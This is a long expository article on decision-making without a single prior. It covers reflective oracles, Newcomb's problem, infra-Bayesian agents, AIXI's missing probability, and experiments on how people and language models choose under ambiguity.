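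Approximate self-knowledge is enough for many purposes. Campbell-Moore describes a result by Paul Christiano and colleagues that an agent can have exact probabilities and, whenever one of them lies strictly between two numbers, be certain that it does. Such an agent gives π a probability of exactly 1/2. If the probability were lower, the agent would be certain that it was lower, and so would be certain of π. If it were higher, the agent would be certain that π was false. At exactly 1/2, the agent knows that the probability is between 0.49 and 0.51 but can't tell whether it is at least 1/2.

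In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano turned this idea into a model of agents that reason about each other. Their *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M can itself query the oracle.

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is below p, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds are needed.

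A liar program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the program would always output 0, and if it were below 1/2, the program would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, so the oracle answers yes half the time. On the earlier graph, randomizing fills the jump at 1/2 with a vertical line that crosses the diagonal. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

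The oracle restores the existence of a solution but not its uniqueness. A program that imitates James outputs 1 with probability 0.9 if the oracle answers yes and 0.1 if it answers no. This now has three consistent solutions instead of two. The probability is 0.9 if the oracle always answers yes, 0.1 if it always answers no, and 1/2 if it answers yes half the time. Agents that share an oracle agree on which solution holds, but someone still has to choose the oracle.

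Randomizing also changes the problem, because Alice's boss refuses her if her credence is exactly 1/2 rather than tossing a coin. But in practice no boss can read a credence exactly. If he misreads it by a random amount of up to 0.01 in either direction, with every error equally likely, her chance falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as her credence rises from 0.49 to 0.51, so a credence of 1/2 is stable. The oracle therefore seems a reasonable model of agents that know each other imperfectly. It is less convincing for a program whose exact credence another program can look up, unless both programs are designed to randomize.

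Recent theories of AI agents build on this work. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, a 2025 paper by Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and colleagues, uses reflective oracles to define a class of strategies. The class contains every computable strategy, as well as the best strategies for agents unsure which members of the class they face. The paper applies this result to agents that predict their own behavior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues (2025), likewise gives an agent beliefs about its own future actions as well as its observations, so that it can reason about other agents that run similar algorithms. These theories give single-prior agents a consistent way to reason about themselves, but they don't show that agents must reason about themselves that way.

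### Newcomb's problem

An agent's choice can also be evidence about a state that it doesn't cause. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known example, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice people make.

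| Act | Million in the box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

With these states, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. Any agent that uses the same P for both acts and respects dominance will take both boxes. Causal decision theorists accept this, because the choice can't change what is already in the box.

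Evidential decision theorists use the probability of each state given the act. If you take one box, the million is 99 percent likely to be there, so the act is worth $990,000 on average. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent that reasons this way takes one box. No single probability measure over the contents of the box could explain this choice, because taking both is better under every such measure.

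But we can also describe the states differently.

| Act | Prediction is right (99%) | Prediction is wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The probabilities are now the same for both acts, and an ordinary expected utility maximizer takes one box. So the same theory recommends different choices depending on which table we use. Machina's condition, that the choice must not affect how likely the states are, doesn't settle which table is correct until we say what "affect" means. If it means *cause*, the first table is correct, because the contents of the boxes are already fixed and your choice helps to determine whether the prediction was right. If it means *give evidence about*, the second is correct, because your choice is strong evidence about the contents of the box but no evidence about whether the prediction is right.

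Neither Savage's theorem nor Machina and Schmeidler's can decide between these meanings, because both start after someone has chosen the states. An agent can satisfy all their axioms with either table. (Infra-Bayesian agents, which use sets of measures, handle such predictors in another way.)

### Probabilities for one's own options

In Savage's framework, probabilities apply to states and not to acts, so an agent doesn't need to assign probabilities to its own choices. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, acts are propositions and have probabilities too. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected that an agent can't assign probabilities to its options while deliberating about them.

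One of their reasons concerns betting. Suppose you can't decide between tea and coffee, and someone offers you a ticket that pays $1 if you choose tea. You would pay almost $1 for it, because you can make it win by choosing tea. You would pay just as much for a ticket on coffee, for the same reason. The two prices add up to nearly $2, but the probabilities of the two drinks can't add up to more than 1, so the prices can't be your probabilities.

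James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have defended such probabilities. People often have opinions about what they will choose while they are still deciding. For example, someone reading a menu may be fairly sure they will order the same dish as last time. The betting argument shows that bets can't measure these opinions, but it doesn't follow that the opinions don't exist. This reply seems right, because the liar sentence also separates credences from betting prices. But the reply doesn't help anyone who defines belief through choices, as Savage did.

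The dispute matters when the agent's best choice depends on what others expect it to do. In an example that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous, a traveler must go to either Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in the city where he predicted the traveler would go. Suppose Death is right 99 percent of the time, and the traveler has a credence of c in going to Aleppo. The chance that Death is there is

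0.99c + 0.01(1 − c) = 0.01 + 0.98c.

This is below 1/2 exactly when c is below 1/2. A traveler who reasons causally will therefore prefer whichever city they think they probably won't go to. The sentence "I will go to Aleppo" behaves like the probabilistic liar, except when c is exactly 1/2. The traveler is then indifferent between the cities and can toss a coin, which makes 1/2 stable.

If Spohn and Levi are right, the traveler has no credence to put into the formula. The chance that Death is in Aleppo could then be anything from 1 to 99 percent, and the traveler faces ambiguity about their own choice. For a maxmin traveler, the lowest chance of survival in either city is 1 percent. If Death can't predict a coin toss, tossing a coin to choose a city gives a 50 percent chance of survival wherever he is waiting, so this traveler will toss one too.

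## AI agents designed for environments outside their models

AI agents that deal with people, markets and other AI systems are often like the traveler, who cannot predict Death in as much detail as Death can predict the traveler. An agent that learns by Bayes's rule starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of the environment, and a prior over that list. Most theorems about how well such an agent learns assume *realizability*, meaning that the prior gives the true environment positive probability. If no prior available to the agent meets this condition, the agent may be coherent in using a single prior and still perform badly.

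### Why the truth may be missing

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) calls realizability extremely unrealistic for an agent in the physical world. The agent has to calculate with its hypotheses, so none can require more computation than the agent has. But the world contains the agent itself, and perhaps other agents that are more complex. If a predictor called Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would have to include a perfect model of Bob.

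A simple construction leads to the same conclusion. For any program that gives probabilities for the next bit of a sequence, a second program can generate a sequence by running the first and always outputting the bit that was assigned the lower probability. The first program's best guess is then wrong every time. The rule behind the sequence is simple, but following it takes more computation than the first program uses.

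A reader of Gelb's post objected that learning doesn't always require a full simulation. Suppose an agent must find out which of two functions is labeling networks of points. One gives the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the agent can tell them apart by asking about a network of 100 points that are all linked, which the first function labels 100 and the second labels 1. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could specify a set of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe and that an agent could feasibly learn from. This seems right for agents in the open world, though not for a program that plays chess.

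### What a Bayesian learner loses

When the prior includes the truth (a condition called realizability), a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. This covers only the policy the agent follows, so the agent may stay wrong about what other policies would have led to. Without realizability, the guarantee no longer holds. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy said that some guarantees still hold if the environment is *ergodic*, which roughly means that it settles into a fixed statistical pattern. She considers that assumption too strong for realistic cases.

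Gelb illustrates the loss with an agent that believes it is watching a coin with a fixed unknown bias and starts with a flat prior over that bias. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the tosses actually alternate between heads and tails, the agent settles near 1/2, which is wrong but reasonable. If instead the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last, the agent's probability never converges. After 31 tosses it has seen 21 heads and gives heads a probability of 2/3, but the next 32 tosses all land tails. It then gives heads a probability of about 0.34, and the next 64 tosses all land heads. At the start of every run after the first, the agent thinks the wrong side is more likely.

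### Hypotheses about part of the environment

In 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and choice for agents in this position. They set it out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, a series of posts under the names Diffractor and Vanessa. In its simplest form, each hypothesis is a credal set instead of a single measure, so it can describe some features of the environment and leave the rest open. The agent evaluates a policy under each hypothesis by its lowest expected utility over the measures in the set, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule.

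Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits can be anything, even a sequence no computer could produce. The hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" is the set of all probability measures that assign this claim probability 1, whatever they imply about the odd-numbered bits. Suppose the agent can bet $1 at even odds before each bit, or pass.

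| Policy for each pair of bits | Odd bit, worst case | Even bit | Lowest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on 0 both times | −$1 | $1 | $0 |
| Pass on the odd bit, bet on 0 for the even bit | $0 | $1 | $1 |

The agent chooses the third policy and gains $1 per pair without predicting any odd bit. An agent with a single measure must give each odd bit an exact probability, and will bet whenever that probability isn't 1/2. If a more powerful program chooses the odd bits to defeat this agent, the agent can lose every bet. Kosoy describes Bayesian agents as having a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", since they can only use hypotheses they can compute.

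But a single prior can sometimes learn a pattern that covers only part of a sequence. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) considers sequences in which each even bit repeats the bit before it. Solomonoff's prior isn't generally guaranteed to predict well if the process behind the sequence isn't computable, and for some of these sequences the probability it gives the correct even bit doesn't approach 1. However, a normalized version, which rescales the predictions so that they sum to 1, does learn any computable pattern of this kind. So Bayesian reasoning as such doesn't prevent an agent from learning these patterns. Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, though, so this result doesn't give real agents a method they can use.

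Infra-Bayesian agents also need several hypotheses, such as "the even bits are all 1" or "each even bit repeats the one before it". The agent puts a prior over these credal sets and averages their lowest values:

V(policy) = w₁ × (lowest expected utility over C₁) + w₂ × (lowest expected utility over C₂) + …

If the true environment lies inside one of the sets, the hope is that the agent will learn this and exploit it.

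### An update that remembers the other branches

A maxmin agent that updates measure by measure may abandon its plans, as it does in Ellsberg's urn after learning that the drawn ball is not yellow. Kosoy and Appel wanted a dynamically consistent update. Their post explains the idea with an agent that sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent can't assign probabilities to two possible environments.

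- In the *copy* environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that landed up and 0 otherwise.
- In the *reverse heads* environment, it gets 0.5 on tails whatever it says. On heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

| Plan | Copy | Reverse heads | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that landed up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
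| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to always say "tails". But if the coin lands heads, an agent that considers only what can still happen has no reason to keep to this plan, because each answer is worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other.

The infra-Bayesian agent remembers what it would have received on tails, which is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the copy environment and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the other. It adds these amounts to what it can still get.

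- Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 or 0.25 + 0 = 0.25, so its lowest value is 0.25.
- Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 or 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so its lowest value is 0.5.

It therefore says "tails", as planned. In general, the update replaces each measure with a pair. The first part is the measure restricted to the states that are still possible, without rescaling it to sum to 1, so a measure that gave the observation a low probability now has less influence. The second part is a number b, the expected utility from the branches that didn't occur. The update then rescales all the pairs in the same way, which doesn't change how the agent ranks acts. If the agent has only one measure, b adds the same amount to the value of every act, and the update reduces to Bayes's rule.

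In Ellsberg's urn, b is 100 times the probability of yellow. So when the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the bets on black and red keep the values they had as plans, and the agent still bets on black. It acts like the resolute agent and violates consequentialism in the same way, except that the plan is built into its beliefs.

This is also why Epstein and Le Breton's argument for a single measure does not apply to the agent. The argument requires updated preferences to satisfy P4, and in the version of the urn where yellow pays $50, this agent's do not, because the color on which it wants the larger prize depends on what the prizes are. An agent that accepts such preferences can be fully dynamically consistent without a single prior.

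### Predictors and Newcomb's problem

Gelb uses Omega to show what can go wrong for an agent with a single prior. There are two questions, each with an even chance that the answer is "yes". Omega can foresee the answers and how an opponent would respond, and chooses which question to ask. The opponent may decline or bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong.

Bob has one measure over the answers and Omega's choice, and he assumes that his response affects neither. Whichever question he hears, one answer must seem at least 50 percent likely to him, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents and bets. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. Omega can ask one he would get wrong in all other cases, which gives him an average result of

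0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475.

An infra-Bayesian agent, Ingrid, has a set of probability measures that covers every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever answers she plans to give, betting loses money on average under at least one of these measures, so she declines. Gelb admits that Bob could also avoid losing by dropping the assumption that his response makes no difference. If Ingrid can choose her answers by tossing a coin that Omega can't foresee, she gains 5 cents on average, so she should bet. The example mostly counts against assuming that a predictor's behavior doesn't depend on the agent's response.

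Kosoy and Appel handle Newcomb's problem with what they call the *Nirvana trick*. They define one environment for each possible prediction and add an imaginary infinite reward if the agent proves the prediction wrong.

| Act | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite reward | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | infinite reward | $1,000 | $1,000 |

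Wrong predictions are never the worst case, so the agent ignores them and takes one box. The trick encodes "this cannot happen" for an agent that considers only worst cases, though it looks artificial. With an infinite reward, it works only for policies that don't randomize.

In *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1 million only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying gains the agent $499,950 on average, but an agent that sees heads and considers only what can still happen will refuse. According to Kosoy, infra-Bayesian agents pay, because they choose whole policies and take into account what would have happened on tails.

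Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. (RL, or reinforcement learning, is learning from rewards by trial and error.) In their Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box is worth 10α and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. Their agent switched its choice at that point. But they had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so each policy had only one measure and the agent had no worst case to look for. The agent succeeded because it let the probabilities depend on its policy, which an agent with exact probabilities can also do.

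### What the agent can guarantee

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove bounds on how quickly such agents can learn. In each of T rounds, the agent chooses an action, sees a result and receives a reward from 0 to 1. A hypothesis assigns each action a closed, convex set of probability distributions over results. It counts as true if each result is drawn from some distribution in the set for the chosen action. That distribution may change from round to round, even in response to the agent's past behavior and to its disadvantage. The proofs assume that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true in this sense.

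A hypothesis guarantees some average reward to an agent that knows it and plays the best action. The agent's *regret* is how far it falls short of that guarantee:

regret = T × (highest guaranteed reward per round) − (expected total reward),

calculated for the worst environment that fits the hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if regret grows no faster than some power of T below 1, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. The usual standard in work on adversarial environments is the best single action in hindsight. They avoid it because an earlier result shows that, for some environments of this kind, regret by that standard grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

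The algorithm estimates the environment with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some starting wealth, and the algorithm sets odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept differing from a true hypothesis's predictions, its bettor would eventually hold more than the market's total wealth. That is impossible, so the total disagreement must be limited. Another bettor profits when the odds are too optimistic about rewards. The agent then chooses actions that either earn nearly as much as the plausible hypotheses predict or help to tell those hypotheses apart.

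The table gives the bounds for two special cases, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first has T episodes of H steps each, S situations the agent can be in, and A actions it can take. In the second, a *linear bandit*, each hypothesis corresponds to a point in a Z-dimensional space, and the bounds also depend on geometric quantities that the table omits.

| Problem | Earlier bound | New bound |
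|---|---|---|
| Episodes | H²·(S·A·T²)^(1/3) | H·√(S³·A·T) |
| Linear bandit | Z²·√T | Z·√T |

Halving the agent's average regret takes eight times as many episodes under the earlier bound for episodes and four times as many under the new one. The new bound grows faster with S, so it is an improvement only when T is large. It also assumes a limit on total reward that the earlier bound didn't require, which accounts for one factor of H.

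These results are strong because the guarantee holds whatever process generates the odd bits in Kosoy's example. But the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one exists for the episodes problem. This matters because the theory starts from the premise that agents have limited computing power. The setting also gives the agent a fresh start in every round, whereas some real mistakes, such as a robot driving off a cliff, are irreversible.

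### Hopeless hypotheses

It is unclear how an agent that considers only worst cases could ever decide anything. For example, a person might be struck by a meteor in the next minute, in which case nothing they do now matters much.

Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that the agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis but averages across hypotheses. Suppose it gives 95 percent probability to the hypothesis that two slot machines work normally, with average payouts of 0.7 and 0.3, and 5 percent to the hypothesis that anything may happen, including a meteor that makes both machines worth 0. The machines are then worth 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 and 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. The second hypothesis adds 0 to both values, so it doesn't affect which machine the agent prefers.

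The reply depends on those weights. If the agent instead put both claims into one credal set, each machine would be worth 0 and the agent would have no preference between them.

The argument also requires the worst case under the bleak hypothesis to be the same for every act. In the bits example, suppose the agent gives probability w to "every even bit is 0" and the rest to "anything may happen". Under the second hypothesis, betting might lose $1 while passing is safe. A single bet on an even bit is then worth w − (1 − w) dollars to the agent, so it passes unless w is above 1/2. But if it expects 1,000 such bets, it can plan to keep betting until its first loss. This plan gains $1,000 under the first hypothesis and loses at most $1 under the second, so it is worth following whenever w is above 1/1,001. Worst-case reasoning is therefore much less paralyzing when an agent can try something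 while risking only a small loss, and then stop.

Some mistakes are too harmful to learn about by making them. Aryal and colleagues tested agents on two slot machines that paid 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the machine that paid more often also had a small chance of costing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents began with a probability of 99 or 1 percent. The table shows the Bayesian agents that always chose the machine with the higher expected value.

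| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent beat only the Bayesian whose prior was badly wrong, and its caution greatly reduced its reward when most worlds were safe. The comparison is also somewhat biased in its favor. The results imply that the better machine gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian that knew which machine paid more often would therefore avoid that machine if it put the probability of a risky world above about 4 percent, and it would then have done as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in the risky worlds.

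### AIXI and its missing probability

Ambiguity can also arise inside a theory that set out to use a single prior. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a model of ideal intelligence. It is an uncomputable agent that uses an interactive version of Solomonoff's prior to maximize its expected total reward, with less weight on later rewards. Like Solomonoff's prior, AIXI's belief distribution ν is a *semimeasure*, so for a history x,

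ν(x) ≥ ν(x followed by 0) + ν(x followed by 1),

and the two sides may differ. No algorithm can close the gap by identifying in advance all the programs that stop producing output.

Theorists have often interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument for this and find it equally natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. Suppose ν gives probability 0.5 to the next bit being 0 and 0.3 to its being 1. If the missing 0.2 is ignorance, it could be split between the two bits in any way, so the agent has a credal set in which the probability of 0 ranges from 0.5 to 0.7. The Choquet integral of a utility function with respect to ν then equals the lowest expected utility over this set.

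The choice of interpretation can reverse the agent's decisions. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent chooses 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward. Each time it chooses 2, the interaction has a 1/2 chance of ending before the agent gets the reward. Rewards at step t have weight 2^(−t).

- Always choosing 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.
- If the missing probability is death, always choosing 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent should choose 1.

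If we interpret the missing probability as ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation it considers possible. The only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives 1 at every step. Always choosing 2 then has a value of 1 from those minimum rewards, plus 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 from the extra reward when the agent does receive 2. The total of 4/3 exceeds the safe policy's value of 1, so the supposedly pessimistic agent takes the perilous action because it doesn't consider a reward of 0 possible. If 0 is also a possible reward, the worst continuation gives 0 at every step and the value returns to 2/3.

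Wyeth and Hutter prove this last point in general. When there are finitely many possible rewards, all nonnegative and including 0, AIXI's standard value for a policy equals the Choquet integral. AIXI, the leading model of an ideal agent with one prior, therefore chooses as a maxmin agent with a credal set would. We can equally describe it as maximizing expected utility with one ordinary measure over histories that may end.

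The interpretations differ more when rewards are negative. If death ends all rewards, an agent that expects only negative rewards has a reason to seek death. An agent that interprets the gap as ignorance has no such reason, because it assumes the worst rewards will continue.

Wyeth and Hutter also compare how hard the values are to compute. Suppose the utility function is nonnegative and continuous, so that the distant future makes little difference to it. Suppose also that a program can approximate both the utility function and the belief distribution from below, with estimates that rise toward the right answer but no way to tell how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can then approximate the Choquet value of a policy, and of the best policy, from below too. Under the death interpretation, values don't always have this property. The advantage is modest, because existing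 methods for approximating AIXI need only a weaker property. Wyeth and Hutter also acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and suggest that a better-justified way of rescaling the probabilities might be an alternative.

### Have these agents done without a prior?

An infra-Bayesian agent still puts a prior over its credal hypotheses, and Appel and Kosoy's bettors start with chosen amounts of wealth. These weights need as much justification as any other prior. Choosing them by simplicity would again make them depend on a reference machine. The agent also can't do without them, as the reply about hopeless hypotheses shows.

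But a prior over credal sets is not a probability measure over states. An agent that assigns probability 1 to the credal set for Ellsberg's urn will still prefer bets I and IV, which violates P4*. If the agent can randomize in secret, Wald's theorem suggests that some single prior would fit its overall policy. But that prior may change whenever the prizes change, and the agent can find the policy without knowing the prior.

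Savage's axioms do not require an agent to give the truth positive probability, so none of this refutes them. Bob and the agent that misjudges the coin are both coherent. The case for infra-Bayesianism rests on performance, and is strongest where an agent can identify some reliable regularities, cannot model the rest and can tolerate missing opportunities. In other settings, a rough single prior may do better, as it did in the mostly safe worlds.

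A defender of a single prior could therefore call infra-Bayesianism a useful approximation for agents too small to hold the right prior. Making the agent bigger doesn't solve the problem, though, because a bigger agent is still part of the world it has to model. Reflective oracles partly solve this, since agents that share one can have exact probabilities for an environment that includes themselves. But no physical computer can run such an oracle exactly, so real agents will still need some way to act when every hypothesis they can compute is false.

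## How people and language models choose when probabilities are unknown

Experiments can show whether a single prior describes an agent's choices, but not whether rationality requires one. Even if everyone made the choices Ellsberg described, they could all be mistaken. The evidence still matters for prediction, because a theory that assumes a single prior will mispredict some choices of an agent that doesn't act on one.

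### Dividing money among three securities

Ellsberg's bets yield only a couple of either-or choices per person. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) uses much richer data, which David Ahn and colleagues collected for a 2014 paper. Each of 154 people divided a budget among three securities 50 times, at prices that changed every round. Each security paid one token in one of three states. The subjects knew that one state had probability 1/3 and that the other two shared the remaining 2/3, so the states correspond to the red, black and yellow balls in Ellsberg's urn.

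Dembo and colleagues describe a pair of choices that no single prior allows. Call the security with known odds K and the other two A and B, and suppose someone spends 300 cents in each of these rounds:

| Round | Price of A | Price of K | Price of B | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cents | 5 cents | 8 cents | 18 A, 20 K, 16 B |
| 2 | 8 cents | 5 cents | 4 cents | 16 A, 20 K, 18 B |

In round 1, buying 20 of A and 18 of K instead would have saved 2 cents. If A were at least as likely to pay as K, that would have been a better purchase, so the person must give A a probability below 1/3. By the same reasoning, the person must also give B a probability below 1/3 in round 2, but the two probabilities must add up to 2/3.

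This argument assumes that the person respects dominance, but not that they maximize expected utility. A maxmin agent with logarithmic utility would buy exactly these amounts if the probabilities in its credal set ranged from 0.24 to about 0.43 for both A and B.

### How well one prior fits people's choices

Hardly anyone is perfectly consistent over 50 rounds, so Dembo and colleagues measure how far each person falls short. They shrink all the person's budgets by the same percentage and ignore any alternative that the smaller budget couldn't buy. The score is the fraction of each budget that remains after the smallest cut that makes the choices fit the theory. A score of 0.9 means that, according to the theory, the person wastes up to 10 percent of each budget. The two rounds above would score 0.993 for the theory that each security has a 1/3 chance of paying, because the better purchase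 saved only 2 cents out of 300.

They apply four tests, each stricter than the one before.

- Utility. The choices fit some continuous ranking of purchases on which more tokens are better.
- Multiple priors. The ranking also treats A and B alike, and respects dominance given the known probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The usual theories with sets of measures pass this test if they treat A and B alike.
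- Probabilistic sophistication. The ranking treats all three securities alike, as though each had a 1/3 chance of paying.
- Expected utility. The person also values a purchase at the average utility of its three possible payoffs.

They also test a "kinked" model, a form of alpha-maxmin that can give extra weight to whichever of A and B pays less. The model belongs to the multiple-prior class and includes expected utility as a special case. But it can fit a person's choices better or worse than probabilistic sophistication.

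| Theory | Scores above 0.85 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Probabilistic sophistication | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Kinked model | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Whole multiple-prior class | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

A looser theory always fits at least as well as a stricter one it contains, so the multiple-prior class might fit better than probabilistic sophistication only because it is looser. To check this, Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who chose at random but fitted probabilistic sophistication as well as the real subjects did. Allowing multiple priors improved the real subjects' scores more than the simulated subjects' scores. The single prior the researchers used, equal probabilities, was not an unfavorable choice, since it fitted about as well as any other.

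In a second experiment, 168 people did the same task knowing that each of the three states had a probability of 1/3. Their scores for probabilistic sophistication and expected utility were statistically indistinguishable from those of the people who faced ambiguity. This result is harder for defenders of sets of priors to explain, because if ambiguity were the main reason people depart from a single prior, we would expect smaller departures when the probabilities are known.

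Dembo and colleagues reply that ambiguity creates a different kind of departure, which multiple priors can accommodate. They treat the multiple-prior score as having no counterpart when the odds are known, but one could calculate it by arbitrarily singling out one of the three securities. If multiple priors improved the scores just as much when the odds are known, ordinary mistakes would explain the improvement better than ambiguity does. The simulation doesn't rule out that explanation, because real people's mistakes are probably less random than the simulated ones.

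Subjects also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. One put nearly everything into the cheapest security and scored 0.994 for expected utility. Another bought almost equal amounts of A and B in nearly every round, which removes the ambiguity. That subject scored 0.928 for the multiple-prior class, 0.852 for the kinked model and only 0.660 for expected utility.

The kinked model fitted 66 of the 154 subjects better, probabilistic sophistication fitted 69 better, and the two fitted the other 19 equally well. Probabilistic sophistication allows any value function that treats the three securities alike, while the kinked model keeps expected utility for known odds. Someone with Allais's preferences and a mild dislike of ambiguity could therefore end up in either group, so the counts don't measure how many subjects disliked ambiguity. The kinked model's estimates suggest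 that the dislike was usually mild. On a scale where 0.5 is expected utility and 1 is complete pessimism about A and B, the best-fitting value was below 0.65 for nearly everyone.

No subject's choices fitted probabilistic sophistication perfectly, and only 20 subjects' choices fitted any utility function perfectly. The other 134 subjects each contradicted themselves at least once, buying A rather than B in one round and B rather than A in another, when they could afford either in both rounds. Dembo and colleagues interpret such reversals as failures of completeness, which would support theories like Bewley's. But the reversals could equally be mistakes, since subjects had to pick points on a three-dimensional graph.

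Repeating the task on another day would help separate slips from stable attitudes. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues, 2026) describes 4,486 stakes on urn bets with known and unknown odds. The data allow some checks of this kind because 15 of the online participants took part four times.

### What language models choose

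Many language models also favor known odds. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two urns. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mixture. Both urns paid the same prize, such as $30, for drawing a red ball. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B, and varied the prize, the wording and the order of the options.

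Most of the models chose the urn with known odds almost every time, far more often than people typically do. When the smaller Qwen3 model reasoned before answering and knew the odds, it chose almost exactly by expected payoff, so a dislike of risk doesn't explain the preference for known odds, at least in that model.

A single prior could produce these choices, which Tak and colleagues call near-complete ambiguity aversion. Both urns paid only on red, so a model that gave red a probability of 0.45 in the unknown urn should have chosen the known one. A model that gave it exactly 0.5 would have been indifferent and could have chosen the known urn every time. To rule out a single prior, the researchers would also have had to offer bets on black and make the unknown urn pay slightly more.

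Some of the answers didn't reflect preferences about urns. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B, which answers without reasoning first, seemed neutral but mostly followed the order in which the options appeared. The larger Qwen3 model's answers were erratic and varied with whether it reasoned first. The smaller Qwen3 model chose the known urn somewhat more often when a prompt asked it to act sad, but less often when the researchers induced sadness by altering its internal activations.

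Tak and colleagues also found that models that reason before answering comply better with four axioms, including completeness and independence. But the questions about independence gave all the probabilities, and the prompts told the models to maximize their monetary gain, so this result doesn't show that the models have a single prior for unknown odds.

Prompts and background information also affected the answers in a study of older models. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked each of twelve models sixteen questions from psychology experiments, 100 times per question. Larger and newer models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions and mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions.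 One of those six concerns ambiguity, but the totals combine it with questions about risk and time, so we can't tell from them how the models treat unknown odds.

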